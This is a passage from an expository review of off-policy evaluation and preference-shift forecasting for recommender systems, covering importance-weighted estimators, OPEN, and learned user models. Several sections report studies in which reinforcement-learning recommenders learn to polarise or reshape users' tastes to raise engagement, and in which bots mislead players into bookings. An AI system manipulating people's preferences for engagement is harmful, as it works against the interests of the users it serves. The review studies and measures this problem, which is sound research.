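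In the news app, 1% of the readers in the log saw outrage stories at both visits. Each gets a weight of 10 × 10 = 100, and their average click rate is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.01 × 100 × 0.25 = 0.25. 81% of readers match the plain policy, each with a weight of about 1.23, and the estimate is 0.20. Both estimates are now correct, so they rank the two policies correctly.

This approach makes the estimate less precise. In a log of 10,000 readers, about 100 saw two outrage stories, and the standard error of the outrage estimate is about 0.038, not much less than the 0.05 difference between the two policies. A live trial with 57 readers would be equally precise.

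Precup and colleagues point out that some of this weighting is unnecessary. A click on the first visit can't depend on the story at the second, so it needs only the first ratio. With w₁ and w₂ for the ratios at the two visits, the *per-decision* estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ ½ (w₁ r₁ + w₁ w₂ r₂)

where the sum runs over the n readers. First-visit clicks on outrage stories now count whatever the reader saw next, so ten times as many readers contribute to that part of the estimate. Precup and colleagues proved that the result is still unbiased. In the example it reduces the standard error to 0.032. Self-normalising the original estimator, which here means averaging over the 100 or so matching readers, reduces it to 0.029.

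They compared the methods on 100 randomly generated decision problems, with up to 1,000 logged sequences for each. The target policy chose one action 80% of the time and the other 20%. The plain trajectory weights gave erratic estimates that improved slowly, and self-normalisation helped a great deal. The per-decision version did reasonably well in the long run when the logging policy chose evenly between the two actions, but its estimates improved slowly when the logging policy reversed the target policy's probabilities.

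Longer sequences are much harder to evaluate because the weight gains another factor at every visit. If the news app's readers visit ten times, only one in ten billion sees nothing but outrage stories, so a log of everyone on Earth would contain fewer than one such reader on average. The plain policy would still match 35% of readers. Researchers can therefore use the log to evaluate the plain policy, which resembles the old one, but not the outrage policy, which would change people.

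Even a modest change of policy becomes expensive after enough visits. Suppose the new policy shows outrage stories 20% of the time instead of 10%. Each visit multiplies the average squared weight by

0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 ≈ 1.11

A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted readers would be as informative as the log by dividing the number of readers by the average squared weight. By this rule, a log of 100,000 readers is as informative as about 35,000 equally weighted readers after ten visits each, and about three after 100 visits. Goli and colleagues measured a change in Pandora listeners' behaviour that developed over 21 months, or more than 600 visits for a daily listener.

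Many logs lack the data the method needs, even for short sequences. Liu and colleagues note that public datasets used to test bandit algorithms often contain ratings or other feedback but not the sequence of recommendations each user received.

*Tree backup*, the most accurate method in Precup and colleagues' longer runs, doesn't use the ratios. It keeps a table of the estimated future reward from each action in each situation a user can be in. It then works through the logged sequences, using the table's estimates for actions the target policy might have taken instead of the logged ones. It doesn't need the logged propensities, but it needs a complete description of the user's situation at every step.

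That description is easy if only the last story affects how the app's readers respond. The log shows how readers respond to an outrage story after a plain one and after another outrage story, and chaining these steps gives a ten-visit value of (0.10 + 9 × 0.40)/10 = 0.37 for the outrage policy. But suppose readers get sick of outrage after the fifth story in a row and delete the app. Only one run of five visits in 100,000 consists entirely of outrage stories, so a typical log would contain almost no evidence of this, and the click rate in the table would still be 0.40. The log also doesn't record what a person has come to want, so an analyst who needs this must infer it with a learned model of preferences.

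### Preferences that drift by themselves

Tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as the weather, the news or growing older. Researchers call this *passive* change, as opposed to the *active* change that the policy causes. Passive change is easier to handle because it would have happened under any policy.

In *When People Change their Mind*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) assume that a policy's value changes by at most k from one moment to the next. An inverse-propensity estimate of the current value, averaged over a log of length t, can then be wrong by as much as k(t − 1)/2, so a longer log may make the estimate worse. If a click rate can drift by 0.1 percentage points a day, an average over 100 days could be almost five points away from today's rate.

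Their *sliding-window* estimator uses only the most recent τ observations, which limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2. In the same example, using the last 11 days limits it to half a point, but the standard error is about three times as large because there is only a ninth of the data. Another version keeps the whole log and gives older rows steadily less influence:

V̂ = [(1 − α)/(1 − αᵗ)] Σᵢ αᵗ⁻ⁱ wᵢ rᵢ

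When α is close to 1, old rows lose weight slowly, so the estimate is steady but slow to reflect a change. A smaller α has the opposite effect.

The researchers tested these estimators with data from the music site LastFM and the bookmarking site Delicious. They sorted each site's users into ten groups by taste, then simulated a single user whose tastes passed from group to group over a million interactions, either gradually or in sudden jumps. The mean squared errors on LastFM, in thousandths, were as follows:

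| Estimator | Gradual change | Sudden change | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole log | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Sliding window | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Fading weights | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The results on Delicious were similar. Both new estimators performed fairly well under sudden jumps, which their theory doesn't cover, and lost a little accuracy when nothing changed. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Jagerman and colleagues chose the window length and fading rate that gave the lowest error against the known truth, which an analyst with a real log wouldn't have. An adaptive version, which estimates the speed of drift from the log, did about as well, but the researchers tuned its own settings in the same way.

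More recent work tries to predict a policy's future value instead of its current one. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) does this using patterns that repeat, such as weekends, seasons and holidays. To evaluate a policy for next Saturday, its estimator can give past Saturdays an extra weight of about 7 and other days a weight of zero, then use a reward model to adjust for effects these patterns don't capture. The paper models the average reward as a function of the time, the context and the action, so what the policy showed people earlier is included only if the context records it.

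These methods can't repair the estimate for the news app. Suppose its readers keep coming back, and only the last story they saw affects how they respond to the next one. Under the old policy, at every visit after the first, a tenth of them have just seen an outrage story, so the logged click rate on outrage stories stays at 0.13. A window of any length gives 0.13, and a trend line through it is flat. Under the outrage policy, the rate would be 0.40. A log with no drift is evidence that readers are stable under the old policy, but the new policy might still change them.

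### Forecasting changes that the policy causes

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) propose OPEN, a method that handles passive change, active change and mixtures of the two. They illustrate the problem with a robot that earns 8 for a day's task if it walks and 10 if it runs. Running wears out the motors, which reduces the next day's earnings from both walking and running. An analyst who blames the decline on outside causes will recommend running every day, because running always earns more that day, and this will make the damage worse.

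OPEN divides a single long history into episodes, such as days. Weighting the whole history would mean multiplying ratios over thousands of days, with only one history to average over. OPEN multiplies ratios over just two neighbouring episodes at a time and relies on an assumption for the rest. The system may change, but the way it changes must stay the same. More exactly, the target policy's performance in the next episode may depend only on its performance in this one and on which policy is running now:

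Pr(next performance | full state of the system, policy now running) = Pr(next performance | current performance, policy now running)

The news app satisfies this if only the last story matters. Here we follow one reader over thousands of visits and treat each visit as an episode. The outrage policy's performance at each visit is 0.10 if the reader last saw a plain story and 0.40 if they last saw an outrage story, so we can infer everything relevant about the reader from the current performance.

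OPEN first estimates how the outrage policy would have performed at each past visit. It counts a click on an outrage story as 10 and everything else as zero, which is right on average. But extending these estimates into the future would give a wrong forecast. The old policy usually follows an outrage story with a plain one, after which the reader's interest in outrage drops back to 0.10. The old policy's switch to plain stories causes this drop, but in the series of estimates it looks as if outrage quickly loses its appeal on its own.

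A second correction removes this effect. OPEN multiplies the next visit's estimate by the importance weight of the current visit, which is 10 if the reader is now seeing an outrage story and zero otherwise. On average the result is 0.40, the performance that would follow if the outrage policy were running now. In symbols, with Jᵢ for the target policy's performance in episode i, Ĵᵢ for its estimate and ρᵢ for the weight of the whole episode, Chandak and colleagues proved that

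E[Jᵢ₊₁ | Jᵢ, target policy running] = E[ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁ | logging policies running]

where the right-hand side is for the same state of the system in episode i.

The remaining task is to learn the rule that links one episode's performance to the next. An ordinary regression of the next value on the current one fails because the current value is only a noisy estimate. In the news app it is always 0 or 10, never 0.10 or 0.40. If the true rule is that performance is multiplied by θ each time, the fitted multiplier approaches

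θ × S / (S + N)

where S is the average squared performance and N is the average squared noise. For example, suppose performance falls by 10% per episode, so that θ is 0.9, and the noise is as large as the signal. The regression then gives 0.45, and the forecast falls by 55% per episode. A longer log doesn't cure this.

OPEN handles the noise with *instrumental-variable regression*, a technique for inputs that contain errors. It predicts each episode's estimate from the previous episode's estimate, then uses that prediction as the input. The previous estimate is uncorrelated with the noise in the current one, so it can predict only the real performance. This works only if performance in neighbouring episodes is correlated. Chandak and colleagues proved that, when the relationships are linear, the fitted rule converges to the true one as the number of episodes grows. OPEN then applies the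 rule repeatedly to forecast as many episodes as the analyst wants.

They tested OPEN on four simulated systems: the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, a diabetes patient whose body changes periodically regardless of treatment, and a fleet of air ambulances that slow down with use while demand for them rises and falls. In each case, they used OPEN to predict, from 2,000 episodes under one policy, how another would perform over the next 200.

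In the robot test, the logging policy mostly made the robot walk, and the target policy mostly made it run. The target policy's estimated performance fell slowly during the log, and OPEN correctly predicted that it would fall much faster once that policy took over. Across the four systems, an estimator that ignored change became more biased as the changes sped up. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, which allows only for passive change, did better. OPEN did better still, even for the diabetes patient, where the changes were entirely passive. OPEN had no advantage when nothing changed, since the estimator that ignored change also worked well then. Its estimates sometimes varied widely from run to run when the changes were fast.

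None of these systems includes a person whose tastes respond to recommendations, although Chandak and colleagues cite recommenders and social media as motivation. Google's ads-blindness curves are encouraging because they show the kind of regularity OPEN assumes. When a click rate approaches a new level exponentially, the remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, so today's rate and today's ad system are enough to predict tomorrow's rate. But the curves are averages over many people, and Google measured them on users who were being shown the new ads.

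### When current performance is a poor guide

Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that wears out with no visible effect until the day it breaks. Its past performance is flat, so a forecast based on it will also be flat. Similarly, a subscriber might put up with months of irritating recommendations, clicking as usual until the day they cancel.

The same current performance can lead to two different futures. For example, if performance rises and falls in a regular cycle, it passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down. Looking at the last two values solves this problem, and in the experiments OPEN used the last 400. The problem is harder when performance is an average over different kinds of people. In the comics experiment, daily readers and occasional readers responded to repetition in opposite ways. An audience of both could have the same average rating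 today as one in which nobody responds to repetition, yet behave quite differently next month if one kind of reader leaves.

The old policy also limits which changes the log contains. OPEN estimates the effect of an outrage story on readers in the states the old policy left them in, and most of those readers have seen few such stories in a row. Predicting the effect of a hundredth consecutive outrage story means applying the same rule to readers unlike any in the log. Like the other weighted estimators, OPEN can't evaluate an action that never appears in the log.

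OPEN gives a single number with no confidence interval, so an analyst can't tell how far off it might be. Its variance can be high when performance in one episode is a poor predictor of performance in the next. Chandak and colleagues write that using it as it stands where safety is critical would be irresponsible. An analyst who needs an interval may have to use an older method that, unlike OPEN, assumes nothing changes.

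## Predicting preference shifts with a user model learned from logs, 2020–2022

The owners of the invented news app would still choose to show only outrage stories even if they could forecast clicks perfectly. That policy gets more clicks because it changes the readers. A click from a reader it has hooked counts as much as any other, so hooking readers raises the policy's estimated value even when the estimate is unbiased.

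The ranking reverses if the owners score the same stories by the tastes readers had when they first opened the app. The outrage policy then scores 0.10 instead of 0.25, while the plain policy still scores 0.20. The example lists those initial tastes in a table, but an analyst with a real log has to infer them, along with what readers would have wanted under a different policy.

### Why changing users can pay

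Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that people become easier to predict. A *myopic* system, which optimises only the next response, usually doesn't learn to change its audience, because the benefit comes later.

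The researchers showed that a small change to the training procedure can alter this. They built a simulated news site on which showing an article always raised that kind of reader's interest in its topic. They then trained 20 myopic recommenders in parallel, regularly replacing the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose sooner than with ordinary training, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some change in interests, but selecting the most accurate recommenders increased it. A company that tries many recommenders and keeps those with the best long-run engagement makes a similar selection, and could unintentionally end up with one that shifts preferences.

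Reinforcement learning can find such a strategy directly, because it counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service that recommends 30 political articles to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing the other side's articles makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's, an effect based on research into polarisation on social media. The most left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing recommendations would earn 12 clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the 40% to 75%, the simulation's maximum, showing those seven first and 23 left-wing articles afterwards would earn about 18 clicks.

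The trained recommender did something similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring a user's leanings, the second quarter mostly showing articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It could not change the centrist user's tastes, so it left them alone.

A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had got the most clicks per article. The trained recommender therefore gained little from its strategy of polarising people, but it learned that strategy every time the researchers retrained it. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the simple rule's ten random articles would also have come from the opposing side.

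Both studies show that the incentive can exist, but they don't measure how strong it is on real platforms. Companies do optimise for long-run engagement, though. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system, now running on several parts of Pinterest, that rewards recommenders for deeper sessions and for drawing people into new uses of the site. *RecoMind* (2025) reports that a reinforcement learning policy increased the number of videos watched in simulated sessions by 2.9%.

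### From choices to hidden preferences

Most earlier simulations of how recommenders change people used handwritten rules. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the rules from logs instead. Their method represents an item as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at time t as another list of the same length, uₜ. The user's engagement with the item is the dot product uₜ · x. In their experiments, preferences and items are both directions on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

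At each step the user sees a *slate*, or selection of items, and picks one. The method assumes a rule for this choice:

P(x | slate, uₜ) ∝ s(x) × exp(β uₜ · x)

Here s(x) is the item's share of the slate, and β measures how consistently the user picks what they like. Suppose half the slate matches the user's taste exactly and the other half lies at a right angle to it. The user picks the matching kind 73% of the time if β is 1, and 98% if β is 4.

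Without a rule like this, choices don't determine preferences. Someone who picks football over politics 73% of the time may like football much more but choose carelessly, or like it slightly more and choose carefully. Under the rule above, an engagement gap of 1 with β at 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 0.25 with β at 4.

Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on the log. From a user's past slates and choices, it estimates how likely each possible preference is at the next step. The choice rule converts these estimates into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate:

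P(choice) = Σᵤ P(choice | slate, u) × P(u | past slates and choices)

Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the logged choices as well as possible. The network learns about users' preferences only through the choices they lead to, so the log doesn't need to contain the preferences themselves.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, an analyst uses this user model in place of people:

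1. Give the network a user's history and take its estimate of their preferences.
2. Ask the new policy for the next slate.
3. Draw a choice at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of preferences at each future step. The preferences of people in the log have already changed under the old policy, so the method also uses a network to estimate their initial preferences from their later choices. Another network then estimates how their preferences would have changed if a different policy had been used from the start.

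Trajectory weighting uses only real responses, but it has almost no data on policies that treat people very differently from the one that produced the log. A user model can produce a forecast for any policy, including one that gives people experiences nobody in the log has had, but the forecast doesn't show where it goes beyond the data. Li and colleagues' objection to simulators of news readers also applies here, because any error in the model carries over into the evaluation.

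### Which changes count as safe

A forecast of preferences doesn't show whether a change is welcome. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They choose a few developments that they consider fairly safe and measure how far a policy departs from them:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks under the new policy, uₜ is the user's preferences at time t, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have at that time in the safe case. The distance is large when the items picked under the new policy fit the user's preferences under that policy much better than the preferences they would have in the safe case.

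One safe case keeps the user's initial preferences, and the other uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers call *natural preference shifts*. The researchers would prefer to know how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see and consider everything available, but no such data exist. Random slates at least remove the recommender's influence over what people see.

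A policy's overall score is the sum of the engagement its items would get from the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their preferences under random recommendations. A rough version for the news app, with click rates standing in for engagement, looks like this if half of the app's stories are outrage stories:

| Tastes used for scoring | Plain policy | Outrage policy |
|---|---|---|
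| Readers' tastes at the time | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Tastes at the first visit | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 0.163 | 0.175 |
| Sum | 0.563 | 0.525 |

The plain policy wins overall, but the outrage policy does better on the random baseline. Random recommendations would show half of the readers an outrage story on their first visit, so they would hook half of the readers too. If only a tenth of the stories were outrage stories, the scores on that baseline would be 0.193 for the plain policy and 0.115 for the outrage policy. The "natural" baseline therefore depends on the company's catalogue, and filling it with outrage stories makes hooking readers look more natural.

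Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with penalising the wrong kind of shift but object to this way of identifying it. They argue that it ignores which preferences people want to have. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually changed this taste would help its user, but both baselines could penalise the change. Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about such wishes and, ideally, getting their consent before changing their tastes. They admit that a recommender could then influence the wishes as well.

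Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that using it will penalise some harmless policies. They also want to avoid penalising any departure from the initial preferences, because that would freeze people's tastes. Their summed score is a compromise between several imperfect measures, and they chose the equal weights rather than deriving them from evidence.

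### A test on simulated users

All users in the experiments were simulated. Real logs don't contain true preferences, so they can't show whether an estimate of preferences is right.

The simulated users' tastes started near 130° on the circle and changed according to an economic theory in which people adopt tastes they expect to be able to satisfy. These users expected future slates to resemble the current one, so repeatedly showing them one kind of item drew their tastes towards it. Carroll and colleagues also gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate users. Users chose most consistently when their tastes were near 270°, with β at 4, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there. Under random recommendations, tastes tended to drift the other way, towards 80°.

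The log contained 10,000 ten-step trajectories, three quarters for training and the rest for checking the model. In half of the trajectories, the logging policy picked a slate at random at each step from a set of slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise. The network had no access to the rule by which users changed.

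On held-out trajectories, the learned user model predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rule. It also tolerated a moderately wrong choice rule. A worse choice rule made its predictions of users' choices less accurate, which a company could detect in a real log. This check is limited because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

The researchers trained a myopic policy and a reinforcement learning policy to maximise engagement, and trained penalised versions of both to maximise the summed score. The table shows the policies' true scores, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. For these results, the policies learned by interacting directly with the simulated users, as if a company had experimented on real people.

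| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learning policy earned the most engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 for the myopic policy, so it would rank first in any comparison based on clicks. It earned this engagement by pushing nearly everyone's tastes to one part of the circle. The policy's score of −1.09 means that these users would, on balance, have disliked the items they ended up choosing if they had received random recommendations instead. The myopic policy, which optimises only the next click, pushed tastes in the same direction but less strongly.

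The penalised reinforcement learning policy had by far the highest sum, but the researchers had trained it to maximise that sum, so the result shows that the training worked but not that the sum is a good measure of people's interests. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but it is a 30% drop, which a company that depends on engagement would be reluctant to accept.

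### True and estimated scores

A company can't observe its users' true preferences, so it would have to compute these scores with the user model. It would probably also train new policies on the model to avoid experimenting on people. Carroll and colleagues tried both. Each cell below gives the true score followed by the model's estimate.

| Reinforcement learning policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
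|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on users | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on users | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained in the model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

The estimates correctly put both penalised policies far above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues emphasise this comparison, and it's encouraging that a model trained only on slates and choices can predict it correctly. The estimates reverse the order of the two penalised policies, but the two have similar true scores.

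The sizes of the scores are much less reliable. The model gave the unpenalised policy trained on users a score of 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. On the random baseline, it gave the same policy +2.05 instead of −1.09, so a company using the model to reject any policy with a negative score on that baseline would have approved it. The estimate for the unpenalised policy trained in the model was more than twice the true score.

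The model overestimated the two unpenalised policies by 2.58 and 3.81 points, and errors of this size could change the choice between policies whose true sums are closer. The myopic policy's true sum was 3.36 points above that of the unpenalised policy trained on users. Carroll and colleagues didn't report the model's score for the myopic policy, so their results don't show whether the model would have ranked it correctly against the others.

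### Shifts the log rarely contains

The model's errors were largest for the two policies that changed people most, and they made both look safer than they were. Its errors for the two penalised policies were smaller and made them look slightly worse than they really were.

One would expect this from the log. Suppose a policy keeps showing people content within 30° of 270°. In the half of the log with only concentrated slates, about one trajectory in 13 million would contain ten such slates in a row. A user who sees one will usually see something quite different next, which shifts their tastes in another direction. The network can learn how people respond to one or two similar slates in a row, but it has to extrapolate to ten. If it extrapolates from users whose tastes changed little, it will tend to understate the shift. As with a message nobody has sent, two populations could respond differently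 to the tenth slate and still produce practically the same log.

The network's most successful forecast for a new policy was of how tastes would develop under random recommendations, which it predicted closely. This forecast was much easier because random recommendations always show the even mix, and the logging policy showed that mix 80% of the time in half of the trajectories. About 540 of the 10,000 trajectories would therefore have contained only the even mix.

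Understated shifts probably don't explain every error. For the unpenalised policy trained in the model, the estimates based on current and initial preferences were nearly right, and almost all of the error was in the random baseline. To compute that baseline, the model uses choices people made under a manipulative policy to predict what their preferences would have been under random recommendations. In separate tests, Carroll and colleagues found that their network was somewhat worse at this kind of prediction than at ordinary forecasts.

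They argue that real logs usually come from many policies, which gives some hope that the network will generalise to unfamiliar histories. They also say that real people may require much more, and more varied, data than their simulated users did. Variety helps only if it includes long runs of the treatment being evaluated. A platform may have tested hundreds of recommenders, but if each test lasted two weeks and every recommender was optimised for clicks, the log would provide little evidence about the effects of a year of steady pressure in one direction.

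### Evidence from real logs

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on a real platform's logs. The closest later work deliberately tries to shift preferences. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, trained a recommender to lead people step by step towards an item the platform wants to promote. For example, it might guide a science-fiction fan to a comedy by way of *WALL-E* and *Zootopia*. They used real logs of films, games and books, but no live users. A user model trained on the logs supplied the rewards and measured the shift as

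log P(target | history and recommended items) − log P(target | history)

where P is the predicted chance that the user accepts the promoted item.

On data from the games shop Steam, the average shift was 1.12, which roughly triples that chance. When the researchers scored the same recommendations with a different user model, which they hadn't used for training, the shift fell to 0.20, which raises the chance by about 22%. The shift for a rival method, from *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), went from 0.18 to −0.11, so it attracted people to the item under the first model but put them off under the second. The first method's drop was smaller on the film data, from 2.85 to 2.46.

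Hou and colleagues see the remaining gains as evidence that their recommender learned something general, and it ranked first under both user models on all three datasets. This resembles Carroll and colleagues' result, in which the broad ranking held but the size of the shift changed. However, Hou and colleagues' two user models were trained on the same logs, so they could make the same mistakes.

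One likely mistake is confusing influence with taste. People who watch *Zootopia* may be more likely to watch a comedy next because they already liked comedies, not because *Zootopia* changed them. A model that predicts the next film perfectly could still be wrong about the effect of recommending *Zootopia* to someone who wouldn't have chosen it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes separating these two explanations as a long-standing challenge in research on repeated choices. Carroll and colleagues' simulated log largely avoided the problem because its slates were random, but an ordinary recommender picks items to suit each person's tastes.

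Outside causes add to the difficulty. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracked real changes in what people chose, such as one user's sharp loss of interest in children's books, which may mean that a child had grown up. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a survey of this research within a larger study, that work deals mainly with shifts from external causes, not necessarily those that recommendations cause.

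Findings from psychology can be of some help when logs contain little data. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, 2023) presents a model for the music service Deezer based on the finding that interest in something tends to rise over the first few exposures, peak and then fall. A network trained on a log with few repeats might learn only the rise and predict that it will continue. Sguerra tested *Ex2Vec* by predicting what people would listen to later, which checks it against real behaviour but doesn't show how they would respond to a different recommender.

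A company could test a user model more rigorously using a long experiment it has already run. It could train the model only on data from before the experiment, then use it to predict how the groups would diverge. Pandora's 21-month trial of advertising loads would suit this because listeners' behaviour kept changing long after the first month. To check predictions about preferences as well as behaviour, the company would also have to survey people about what they want, as the researchers who studied X's feed did.

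## Predicting responses to persuasion strategies absent from the data, 2022–2025

In *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023), Shapira, Madmon and colleagues used data from a persuasion game that 245 people played on their phones in 2022 and early 2023. They trained models on how one group of players responded to six automated persuaders, then tested whether the models could predict how a second group responded to six others.

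### The hotel game

*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game, with one person playing a travel agent and another the customer. Shapira and colleagues replaced the agent with bots. In each of ten rounds, the bot receives seven real Booking.com reviews of a hotel, with their scores out of 10, and sends the player the text of one. The player either books the hotel or stays at home. A hotel counts as good if its scores average at least 8, and the player earns a point for booking a good hotel or turning down a bad one. The bot's goal is to get a booking whether or not the hotel is good. Players had to earn between 8 and 10 points in a game, depending on the bot, to move on to the next.

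Each bot followed a fixed rule built from at most two levels of yes-or-no questions. The rule could test whether the current hotel was good, whether the last one was, whether the player had booked last time, and whether the player had more points than bookings. Depending on the answers, the bot sent the best review, the worst, or the one closest to the average. These questions and actions could be combined into 1,179 strategies, from which the researchers picked 12.

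The first group of players met a *greedy* bot, which always sent the best review, and an *honest* one, which sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The second group met a *backward-looking* bot. If the player had booked last time, it sent the best review to take advantage of their trust. Otherwise it sent an average one to protect its reputation.

The data contain 87,204 decisions. The first group's 210 players made 71,579 of them, and the second group's 35 players made 15,625. These figures cover only players who beat all six bots, so anyone who gave up is missing, possibly including those who were easiest to mislead.

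### Adding simulated players

The researchers also trained their models on simulated players, who chose at random among three ways of deciding: trusting the bot if its recent reviews had matched the quality of the hotels, booking if a language model judged that the review described a good hotel, or tossing a coin.

To imitate people who learn from experience, each simulated player also had a growing chance of making the right decision. This chance started at zero with each new bot. After every round, the program multiplied the probability of each of the other three methods by 1 − γ, where γ was a random number between −0.001 and 0.01, and assigned the remaining probability to the right decision. On average, this probability reaches about 4% after ten rounds with the same bot and 36% after 100.

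Each simulated player faced six strategies drawn at random from all 1,179, including those reserved for testing. Using four simulated players for each human worked best in one comparison. At that ratio, one pass through the training data would include about four encounters with each strategy. The model could therefore learn about the test strategies only from simulated responses, not human ones. A company could likewise train a model on simulated responses to any strategy it can write down in advance.

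The table shows how often the main model, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), correctly predicted the second group's decisions. About 15% of decisions counted as hard, meaning that 15 copies of the model, trained on human data from different random starting points, made differing predictions about them.

| Training data | All decisions | Hard decisions |
|---|---|---|
| First group's players | 82.6% | 53.7% |
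| First group's players and simulated players | 83.6% | 60.8% |
| Simulated players only | 78.6% | not reported |

An improvement of 7.1 points on 15% of decisions adds about 1.1 points overall, so the hard cases account for the whole gain. Choosing the cases on which the original model was least reliable somewhat exaggerates the improvement. On the decisions that were hard for the model with simulated data, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, from 53.8% to 58.1%. The margins of error reflect differences between the 15 copies, not between the 35 players, so a new set of players could give a different result.

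Simulated players also helped when the strategies were familiar. Models trained and tested on different members of the second group improved from 81.8% to 82.4%, so some of the benefit probably comes from more varied training data in general rather than from preparing the model for new strategies.

### A new rule and a new message

The test strategies were new rules for choosing among old messages. Both groups saw reviews of the same 1,068 hotels, and all the bots chose between the same three moves. A much simpler method can exploit this overlap by predicting that a player will do what most of the first group did after reading the same review. It ignores the bot's strategy and everything that happened earlier in the game, yet it was right 77.4% of the time, only about five points less than the LSTM trained on the same people. On the hard decisions it was right 56.1% of the time, slightly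 more often than that LSTM.

The researchers defend the shared hotels by arguing that a real site's listings change slowly and that two games would almost never contain the same ten hotels. This is reasonable for a travel site that wants to predict how customers will respond to a new ranking rule. But the subscription service's false warning about deleted files is a message its old system never sent. A stricter test would remove a whole type of message, such as reviews that praise the staff, from the training data and then predict how people respond to it.

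The new rules also seem to have been fairly close to the old ones. The researchers trained models on 34 players at a time and tested them on the second group. The models were right 81.8% of the time when the training players had faced the same bots as the second group, and 80.2% when they had faced the other six. Training on all 210 players from the first group more than closed this small gap. Part of the gap may also come from differences between the players, because the first group downloaded the app by November 2022 and the second from December. At least half of all the players were students playing for course credit, and their share may have differed between the groups.

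Another limitation is that the model predicted each decision using the player's actual responses to the unfamiliar bot in earlier rounds. Its prediction for round eight, for example, used the responses from rounds one to seven. A company that hasn't launched its new strategy has no such responses and must simulate the earlier rounds too. It would also want to know the overall booking rate, which an accuracy figure doesn't give. If 17% of predictions are wrong, the predicted booking rate could be off by anywhere from zero to 17 percentage points, depending on how many of the errors cancel out.

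The model predicts players' choices, not their beliefs or preferences. A player who books a hotel may trust the review, or may distrust it but know that about half of the hotels are good. Carroll and colleagues' user model is designed to infer what people want from their choices, but the rules of this game set what players are supposed to want, which is points, so there are no changing tastes to infer.

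### Using predicted choices to compare strategies

In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 408 of the games between two people that Apel and colleagues had recorded. The model correctly predicted 82.4% of customers' decisions on new players and new hotels. They then built an automated agent that used the model's predictions to look ahead and choose the review likely to earn the most bookings over the whole game.

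In simulated games, the planning agent averaged 7.02 bookings out of ten, compared with 6.89 for an agent that always sent the best review. In tests with 100 real people per agent, the planning agent averaged 7.44 and the simpler one 8.03, so the simulation had ranked them in the wrong order.

The simulated average combined six kinds of player that gave conflicting results. When the simulated player was the model used for planning, the planning agent beat the simple agent by 7.12 to 6.77. With a slightly less accurate model, which predicted 80.8% of people's decisions correctly, it lost by 7.82 to 7.04, which was the right ranking. One likely reason is that the planning agent chose its reviews to suit the first model and so could exploit that model's mistakes. Half of the people who faced the simple agent accepted nine or ten hotels, compared with 30% of those who faced the planning agent.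 Among the more selective players, the two agents did about equally well.

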